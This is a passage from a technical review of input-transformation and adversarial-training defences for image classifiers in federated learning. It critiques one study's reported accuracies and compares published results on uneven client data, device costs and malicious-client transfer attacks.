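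They argue that defences should be chained because single defences often fail against strong attacks and each stage should make the next one more effective. They cite a review of 75 experiments in which combined defences consistently did better than single ones. They justify the individual filters with the usual reason that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency.

The first three stages of configuration B therefore all target fine detail, so an attacker who uses coarser patterns could get past them. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests this kind of attack on commercial language models that accept images. Compared with an earlier attack, steering the perturbation towards lower frequencies raised the success rate against one model by 9.3 points under JPEG compression at quality 75. Under light Gaussian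 smoothing, the gains were 8 and 9 points on two of three models, while both attacks almost always failed on the third. Stacking similar filters may therefore add less protection than their separate results suggest.

### The attacked clients gained nothing

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The client columns are averages over the reported test accuracies of individual clients.

| Setting | Global model | Eight other clients | Two attacked clients | All ten clients |
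|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 90.87 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Combined attack, no defence | 49.74 | 85.6 | 9.9 | 70.4 |
| Configuration A | 83.08 | 88.8 | 10.3 | 73.1 |
| Configuration B (with JPEG) | 97.34 | 96.7 | 9.8 | 79.4 |
| Configuration C | 89.98 | 89.3 | 10.3 | 73.5 |
| Configuration D | 98.21 | 97.2 | 9.8 | 79.7 |

An evasion attack harms the clients whose inputs the attacker alters. Those clients had 9.9% accuracy without a defence and between 9.8% and 10.3% with one, so none of the configurations worked by this measure.

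The global figures for B and D can't be equal-weight averages over all the clients. If two clients in ten score 10%, the average is at most 82%, even if the others score 100%. Most likely the global figure is the accuracy of the averaged model on clean test images. In that case the fall to 49.74% and the recovery to 97.34% measure how much poisoned training data damages the shared model. The result could still be useful to the other eight clients, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who alters inputs to a finished model.

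The attacked clients' scores also look wrong for an evasion attack. A successful white-box attack usually drives accuracy towards zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) reports that MNIST's 10,000 test images include 980 zeros, 1,032 twos and 982 fours. The attacked clients scored 9.82% and 9.80% in configurations B and D, and both scored 10.32% in A and C. Models that answer "four", "zero" or "two" for every image would get exactly these scores.

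Such a model ignores its input, so its local training has probably gone wrong. In configuration D, however, the attacked clients had about 90% accuracy on their training images. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which the models used. It rescales a network's internal values with statistics from the current batch during training and with stored averages at inference. If altered images distort the stored averages, a model can train well but give the same answer for every image at inference. Whatever the cause, the scores don't show whether JPEG or smoothing removed any perturbation.

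### Why the defended models beat the undefended one

In configuration B, the unattacked clients reached 96.7% accuracy, nearly ten percentage points above the undefended system without an attack, although transformations like these usually lower clean accuracy.

The undefended model was unusually weak, with an accuracy of only 90.87%. Its reported size is 3,274 parameters and 12.5 megabytes, but 12.5 megabytes would hold about 3.27 million parameters at four bytes each, so the count is probably in thousands. That would make it about twice the size of the 1,663,370-parameter network with which McMahan and colleagues reached 99% on MNIST. Newman and colleagues got 88.5% without a neural network, by comparing each image with a small set of patterns for each digit. Because the undefended model had so much room to improve, anything that helped it train better could look like a successful defence.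 Training on noisy copies may have had this effect, since it works as data augmentation.

The training procedure may also have changed between experiments. The undefended model's final loss was 0.0100, and it misclassified 9.13% of images. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because the model gave the correct class no more than half of the probability. The average loss should therefore be at least 0.063. In the later experiments the loss starts near 2.3, the normal value for guessing among ten digits. Hashmi and colleagues must have computed or scaled the loss differently for the baseline, and they may have changed other things too.

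Comparing the configurations with one another avoids the weak baseline but does not isolate the effect of JPEG. Configurations A and C, the only two with differential privacy, have the lowest accuracy. Differential privacy adds noise that tends to reduce accuracy, so B may look good partly because it omits this step. JPEG and randomised smoothing both appear only in B, and every configuration includes the Gaussian and Fourier filters. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of any of these four stages.

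### Figures that repeat or disagree

Some of these results must be wrong. The logs for B and D show identical accuracy and loss at epochs 1 and 3, although B used JPEG and noise and D used three voting models and adversarial training. D's row for epoch 5 is also identical to B's row for epoch 10. The training accuracies of the eight unattacked clients in C match eight of the ten from the undefended system, in the same order. These look like copying errors, and they make any ranking of the configurations unreliable.

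The comparison table at the end lists configuration B's accuracy as 88.60% instead of 97.34%. It also gives B an undefined "attack resistance" of 83.33%, which is the accuracy configuration C had reached after three epochs.

B raised global accuracy from 49.74% under the combined attack to 97.34%, a gain of 47.60 points. Hashmi and colleagues report a gain of 71.40 points because they subtract 25.94%, the accuracy after the first epoch of a different experiment, in which the attacker altered only the test images. They use the same baseline to calculate the gains for the other three configurations.

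### A budget that allows any image

At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.0, an attacker can turn any MNIST image into any other. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 is already enough to make every image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. The best guess on MNIST is "one", which is right for 1,135 test images, or 11.35%. High accuracy at a budget of 1.0 therefore means that the attack was weaker than the budget allows.

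Forty steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 0.31, far below the budget of 1.0, unless PGD starts from a random point, which Hashmi and colleagues do not mention. A black pixel could rise only to 0.31 and a white one fall only to 0.69, so one-bit rounding would undo both changes, but none of the configurations uses it. At inference, ten steps of the same size would move a pixel by at most 0.08. When the attacker altered only test images, the undefended clients under attack kept 77% accuracy, although an attacker who used the full budget of 1.0 could have fooled them every time.

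The PGD attack also used only the model's gradient, without accounting for the defence, and Hashmi and colleagues leave adaptive and black-box attacks to future work. Existing methods would be enough for an adaptive attack on configuration B, because the blur and a Fourier filter with a fixed cutoff have exact gradients, and BPDA and EOT would handle the JPEG compression and the noise.

### What the chain costs

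| Configuration | Extra processing time (ms) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46.36 | 128 |
| B (with JPEG) | 62.53 | 256 |
| C | 73.87 | 384 |
| D | 249.86 | 512 |

Hashmi and colleagues describe these figures in one place as the extra time per client per training round, and in another as the time per batch. The run times fit the second description. Configuration B took about 35 minutes to train on an ordinary processor, and the undefended model under the combined attack took about 20. If the simulation trained the ten clients one after another, the 15 extra minutes come to 9 seconds per client per epoch. At 62.53 milliseconds per batch, that is about 144 batches of roughly 40 images, which is a normal batch size.

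The measurements do not separate the overhead of each stage. JPEG compression probably adds little, while randomised smoothing runs the model once for every noisy copy, and the number of copies is not given. A separate table lists recommended memory of 512 MB per client for up to ten clients and 4 GB for more than 100. However, every experiment had ten clients, and in federated averaging the work on one device does not depend on how many others take part.

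### Testing the parts and the whole

The 2017 paper *Adversarial Example Defenses* shows how to compare a combined defence with its components. In a centralised experiment, He and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction, a median filter and a detector that combines them. The attacker knew the defence each time and searched for the smallest change to the image that would defeat it. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ size of that change, so a larger number means a stronger defence.

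| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2-by-2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The attack succeeded on every image in all of these tests. On MNIST, the attacker had to make changes 23% larger against the two filters combined than against rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared weaker than rounding alone. This probably means that the attack on rounding was not optimal, since an image that gets past the detector should normally also fool the rounded model. The separate results show that the median filter, the only smoothing in the test, added almost nothing on photographs.

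Carlini and colleagues recommend the same kind of ablation for any defence with several parts. For the four stages of configuration B, a complete version would train the federated model with every combination of stages switched on or off, which makes $2^4 = 16$ versions. Write $A(S)$ for the accuracy with the set of stages $S$, and $G$, $F$, $J$ and $R$ for the Gaussian filter, the Fourier filter, JPEG and randomised smoothing. The average effect of JPEG is then

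$$\Delta_J = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S\subseteq\{G,F,R\}}\Big[A(S\cup\{J\})-A(S)\Big]$$

The eight differences matter as much as their average, because stages that remove the same detail can replace one another. For example, if accuracy under attack were 40% with no filter, 60% with blurring, 58% with JPEG and 62% with both, JPEG would add 18 percentage points alone but only 2 after blurring. Testing JPEG only alone would therefore overrate it, while testing it only by removing it from the full chain would make it look nearly useless.

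The experiment would need these controls:

1. Tune the undefended model first, until it reaches about 99% on MNIST, and keep the network, the number of epochs and the code the same in all 16 versions.
2. Run the complete pipeline once with every stage set to leave the image unchanged. If accuracy differs from the baseline, something other than the defence has changed.
3. Test altered training data and altered test inputs separately, and report attacked and unattacked clients separately.
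4. Attack each version through its own stages, at budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. Accuracy should fall to guessing by 0.5, or the attack is faulty.
5. Repeat each version with several random seeds, since single runs can differ by more than the effect of one filter.

Five seeds for each of the 16 versions make 80 training runs. At 35 minutes each, the time configuration B took, training would take about 47 hours on one ordinary processor, plus the time for the attacks. The same design on CIFAR-10 would take longer but be more informative, because photographs have the fine detail that JPEG and smoothing remove and MNIST digits mostly lack.

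## How uneven client data, limited hardware and malicious clients affect the defence

The ablation described above could run on one computer, with ten simulated clients holding equal shares of MNIST. A real federated system has clients whose data differ, devices with little computing power, and perhaps a few malicious clients. Most measurements under these conditions are of federated adversarial training, the defence that a random input transformation would have to supplement or replace.

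### What adversarial training loses in a federation

Zizzo and colleagues first tested an easy case in which 51 clients held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 75.2% for central training, and accuracy under PGD was 35.6%, compared with 38.6%. The largest loss was on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy under PGD fell from 80.4% to 69.4%.

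Li, Gao and Wang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, trained a larger network, a ResNet-50, with 100 clients, ten per round. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 89.5% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy when centralised, and 81.1% and 39.1% when federated. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the federated model had higher robust accuracy than the centralised one (41.1% against 32.8%) and almost the same clean accuracy. Federation therefore usually lowers accuracy by a few points, but not always.

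Zizzo and colleagues found adversarial training harder on FE-MNIST, which contains handwriting from real people. With 3,500 writers and three clients per round, training failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial. Training converged when clients started with 10% adversarial examples and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. The final model had 72.3% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for central training. An attack with more steps and 40 random restarts lowered the robust figures by another 10–20%. Finding a workable schedule takes many trial runs, which are difficult to arrange when the server can't see the data.

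### How uneven data lower accuracy

Most later studies create uneven data by drawing the clients' shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter sets how equal the shares are. With a parameter of 10, every client gets a similar mix of classes, while with 0.05 a few clients get most of each class.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, proposed DBFAT, which changes adversarial training in two ways.

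1. Each client counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify an image. Images that need few steps lie close to the decision boundary and get more weight.
2. The client penalises its model when the output on an attacked image differs from the global model's output on the clean one. This keeps clients from drifting apart and protects clean accuracy.

*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (Hossain, Fime and Imteaj) compares eight methods, including FAML, which it proposes and which trains on only 20% of the data. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent from both studies. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the model's outputs on each image and its attacked copy. CalFAT corrects for unequal class counts.

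| Training method | Similar data, clean | Similar data, AutoAttack | Uneven data, clean | Uneven data, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues** (parameter 0.5 for uneven data) | | | | |
| Ordinary | 78.8 | 1.2 | 61.1 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 58.8 | 22.1 | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial, TRADES | 68.6 | 20.9 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| DBFAT | 72.2 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 21.2 |
| **Hossain and colleagues** (10 for similar data, 0.05 for uneven) | | | | |
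| Basic adversarial training | 79.6 | 26.3 | 49.1 | 22.5 |
| TRADES | 74.3 | 31.1 | 40.2 | 20.2 |
| CalFAT | 74.2 | 30.3 | 61.0 | 25.7 |
| FAML | 77.8 | 32.5 | 62.3 | 26.5 |

Excluding the PGD run that collapsed to 15%, uneven data lowered the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models by 13 to 34 points and their accuracy under AutoAttack by 3 to 11. This is probably because the images a model still classifies correctly under attack are the easy ones, while uneven data first causes errors on borderline images. A transformation that lowers clean accuracy by another few points would therefore add to the larger of the two losses.

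The collapse to 15.3% clean accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data calls for caution, because Zhang and colleagues report 46.8% for what looks like the same PGD method in a separate comparison of federated algorithms. Accuracy on evenly split data is similar in the two comparisons (58.0% and 58.8%), so the uneven runs probably used different splits or settings. Basic adversarial training does sometimes fail outright, though. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it scored about 19% on both clean and attacked images in tests by Hossain and colleagues, which suggests the model gave nearly every image the same answer.

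As printed, DBFAT's weight for image $i$ is $1 - d_i/\sum_j d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of steps the image needs. In a batch of 50 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.996 and one that needs ten gets 0.96. This difference is probably too small to explain why removing the weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points, so the code may rescale them. FAML scored higher against the iterative attack BIM than against one-step FGSM (45.0% and 37.4% on the most uneven data), which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Its AutoAttack results are more reliable, and there it leads CalFAT by only about one to two points.

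Ding, An and colleagues, in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, offer a reason why attacks and uneven data make each other worse. They bound the distance between one client's gradient and the average gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla R_i(\theta) - \nabla R(\theta) \rVert \le (2\rho L_z + 6L)\,D_i$$

Here $\rho$ is the perturbation budget, and $L$ and $L_z$ measure how fast the loss and its gradient can change. $D_i$ is the largest of three distances: between the client's clean data and all clients' clean data, between the client's attacked and clean data, and between all clients' attacked and clean data. Stronger adversarial examples raise both factors on the right, so clients' updates can drift further apart, though an upper limit doesn't prove that they do.

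### If clients transform their images differently

None of these experiments gave clients different transformations, so what follows is inference. A shared transformation might make clients' data slightly more alike, for example if their cameras save photographs at different JPEG qualities, but it can't change which classes each client holds, which is the difference tested in the table above.

Different transformation settings could make the clients' updates diverge. Suppose one client compresses its photographs heavily and another compresses them only lightly. The first client's images contain little fine detail, so its gradient hardly changes the weights that detect fine detail, while the second client's gradient changes them a lot. If both clients have the same amount of data, averaging their updates changes those weights about half as much as the second client's update would alone. The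 first client also learns to rely more on coarse shapes, which changes weights that both clients use.

We can't tell from the bound above how much this matters. A photograph rounded to 3 bits and one rounded to 5 bits can share only two colour values, 0 and 255. Two clients with identical photographs but these two settings would therefore be almost as different as possible by the distance that Ding and colleagues use, although a person would barely notice the difference. Better evidence comes from central training, where models tuned on one JPEG quality did worse on others.

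Every client uses the same global model, so an attacker can target the clients with the weakest transformation. The server should therefore send the transformation settings along with the weights. If the settings are random, each client should draw a new one for every image from the same distribution, because clients that draw once and keep the result would again have different settings. A direct test would be to train twice on the same uneven data split, once with a common distribution of settings and once with a fixed setting per client.

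### What each defence costs a device

One training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and ten-step PGD adds ten more of each for every adversarial image. The pass counts in the table exclude preprocessing.

| Defence | Forward-backward pairs per training image | Forward passes per classified image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Transformation, one draw | 1 | 1 |
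| Random transformation, average of $n$ draws | 1 | $n$ |
| Adversarial training, half of each batch | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, whole batch | 11 | 1 |
| Adversarial training through a random transformation, ten draws per step | 101 | 1 |

DBFAT also runs the global model once on each clean image and keeps a second copy of the weights in memory. Preprocessing time varies much more than the number of passes. JPEG took about 2 milliseconds per photograph on a desktop computer, while BaRT's chain of transformations took a few hundred milliseconds.

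Adversarial training adds computation only during training, whereas averaging adds it for every image the device classifies. Suppose a client has 500 images, makes five passes over them per round and takes part in 20 rounds. Whole-batch adversarial training adds 500,000 forward-backward pairs, or roughly 1.5 million forward passes if a pair takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Averaging over ten draws adds nine forward passes per classified image, so it reaches the same total after about 167,000 images. A phone that classifies 100 photographs a day would take more than four years to process that many, while a camera that classifies 30 frames a second would take about an hour and a half.

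*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) timed federated adversarial training of vision transformers in three sizes on real hardware, including a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer used in self-driving cars. The times are for one local epoch and one upload over a fast local network.

| Model | Memory | RTX 4090 graphics card | Jetson AGX Orin | Upload from the Orin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-T) | 1.0 GB | 350 s | 990 s | 1.2 s |
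| Medium (ViT-B) | 4.9 GB | 400 s | 1,130 s | 13.8 s |
| Large (ViT-L) | 11.4 GB | 750 s | 2,410 s | 48.2 s |

A client that joined every round would train the medium model for about 78 hours on the Orin at the study's settings of five local epochs and 50 rounds. Lorica freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices, which cuts an epoch to 800 seconds and the upload to under a second, but the 250 epochs would still take about 56 hours. Qi and colleagues did not time ordinary training or any preprocessing. Judging from the pass counts, ordinary training of the medium model should take roughly a tenth of the time, and JPEG compression would add little to it.

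Training with a weaker attack also saves computation. Qi and colleagues varied the PGD strength, which is probably the number of steps, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD rose from 50.7% at strength 3 to 57.5% at 10 and 59.1% at 15, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 60.8% and 57.4%. If these are steps, going from ten to three would save nearly two thirds of the passes and lower robust accuracy by about seven points. The accuracy figures are less trustworthy than the timings, because some of the comparison methods scored higher under attack than on clean images.

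Perhaps not every client needs to train adversarially. In tests by Hossain and colleagues on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, FAML was almost as robust under PGD with one client training adversarially as with all of them doing so. A federation could then leave adversarial training to its strongest device, but it would be relying on that device to be honest.

### Attacks from inside the federation

A client that receives the global model can mount a white-box attack. Li and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, because apps such as Google's keyboard may encrypt the model so that users can't extract it. Their malicious clients behave honestly throughout training, so the server has nothing suspicious to detect. The clients then pool their data, train a substitute model and use it to create adversarial examples that transfer to the global model.

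The experiments used CIFAR-10, split evenly among 100 clients. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the attacker's model that also fool the global model, among images that both models classify correctly before the attack. Li and colleagues report a rate of over 80% with data from three clients, using AutoAttack instead of PGD. Their introduction gives a similar rate for five clients, so the exact number needed is uncertain. With PGD, the attackers needed more data, as the next table shows. The lower rows show results for an attacker who had saved a copy of the global model partway through training, which stopped at about epoch 75.

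| What the attacker used | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1 client | 2.5 |
| Data from 10 clients | 57.7 |
| Data from 30 clients | 83.9 |
| Data from all 100 clients | 68.9 |
| Global model saved at epoch 20 | 90.0 |
| Global model saved at epoch 40 | 91.5 |
| Global model saved at epoch 60 | 94.7 |

The rate falls between 30 and 100 clients because the substitute, unlike the target, was trained centrally. Training the substitute in a federated way raised the rate to 99% with all the data. Data augmentation and a substitute pretrained on ImageNet raised the rate with one client's data from about 3% to 36%.

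Three malicious clients in a hundred would be 30 million people on an app with a billion users. The number of images probably matters more than the share of clients. The attack here used 1,500 images, which one person could collect, although substitute models trained on similar images from outside the federation transferred less well. Small federations are more exposed. With ten clients, a single malicious one reached over 60% and two reached 90%.

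These attacks transferred less often when client data was more uneven, with each client holding fewer classes, and when the server averaged more clients per round. Li and colleagues explain the second effect by showing that averaging the outputs of $n$ independently trained models divides the variance of their error by $n$. This result applies only loosely to federated averaging, which combines weights instead of outputs and starts all clients from the same model each round.

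Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who uses its own local model against other clients' models. They used FedProx, which lets client models differ slightly from the global one. They derive a limit on the gap between the attacker's loss and the victim's loss on the same adversarial example:

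$$\big|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')\big| \le \iota\,\eta\,\lVert p_V - p_A\rVert_1 \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b_V^{\,l}\,G_l$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_V$ are the two clients' class proportions, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of local training steps, $G_l$ is the largest gradient at each step, and $\iota$ and $b_V$ are constants. (The printed theorem adds the last two factors, but the proof multiplies them.) A small gap means that the attack transfers well, so clients with similar class proportions can easily attack one another. The theorem only limits how large the gap can be, so it doesn't show that clients with different proportions are safe. They weren't safe in the experiments, where undefended models scored below 1% with both even and uneven data.

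Adversarial training helped a great deal. Xiong and colleagues also added a module in front of the model, the closest thing in these experiments to an input transformation. It breaks each image into a sum of simple patterns (a singular value decomposition) and multiplies each pattern's strength by a learned weight, so the model can weaken patterns an attacker exploits. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent against VMIFGSM, an iterative attack designed to transfer, at a budget of 8/255.

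| Network and defence | Even data, clean | Even data, attacked | Uneven data, clean | Uneven data, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, none | 94.5 | below 1 | 87.0 | below 1 |
| VGG11, adversarial training | 93.5 | 81.6 | 86.1 | 47.5 |
| VGG11, both | 92.6 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 52.6 |
| WideResNet, none | 88.7 | below 1 | 75.6 | below 1 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 86.0 | 80.6 | 74.5 | 47.5 |
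| WideResNet, both | 86.4 | 83.9 | 77.5 | 56.7 |

The module raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 9 points, with the largest gains on uneven data. Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.0. Xiong and colleagues tested it only together with adversarial training, and they don't say whether the attacker's model included it. Rounding, smoothing and JPEG use fixed rules instead of learned weights, so the module's gains may not carry over to them. On even data, adversarial training lowered VGG11's clean accuracy by only one point, far less than in the other studies. This suggests that the adversarial examples used in training were fairly weak, and the 82% would probably be much lower in a white-box test.

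For JPEG, smoothing and bit-depth reduction, the closest evidence comes from transfer attacks on central models, where JPEG helped little. A malicious client with a saved copy of the global model should be more effective than these attacks because it can run BPDA and EOT on that copy. Judging by the table above, the resulting adversarial examples would usually fool the final model.

Malicious clients can also make a model look safer than it is. Zizzo and colleagues tested Krum, a rule that protects against poisoning by keeping only the client update closest to its neighbours. Attackers controlling 24 of 51 clients submitted updates that hid the model's gradients. On MNIST, the global model appeared to have 82.0% accuracy under PGD, but rescaling its class scores before computing the gradient cut this to 0.3%. A server that runs plain PGD through a rounding or JPEG step would get misleading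 results for any model, so it couldn't tell sabotaged models from sound ones.

### When to add a transformation

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs enough to make a defence with a smaller loss attractive. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the adversarial training method DBFAT raises overall accuracy on evenly distributed client data only if attackers alter more than about 22% of all inputs, counting every error equally. On uneven data the threshold is about 31%. Mild JPEG compression would raise overall accuracy at a far lower rate of attack, but only if the attacker does not account for it.

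Random transformations are a poor choice where clients can read the model's weights and some clients may be hostile. Strong transformations are also a poor choice for clients with few images per class, since the noise experiment on Belgian traffic signs suggests that such clients may never learn to cope with them.

A mild transformation is a reasonable supplement to adversarial training when the model cannot be extracted from the app and the likely attacker is an outsider with a limited number of queries. All clients should use the same settings, and each should measure the loss of clean accuracy on its own data, because a global average can obscure much larger losses at individual clients. Operators should expect little extra robustness beyond what good adversarial training provides. In the speech experiment, random resizing added at most two points against FGSM and PGD, even though the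 attacker did not account for it.

The hardest case is a federation of devices too weak for adversarial training. If one or two stronger clients or a server with public data can do that training, the weak devices can run the resulting model with no extra computation. If nobody can, a random transformation will stop only attacks that don't account for it, and the operator should tell users so.
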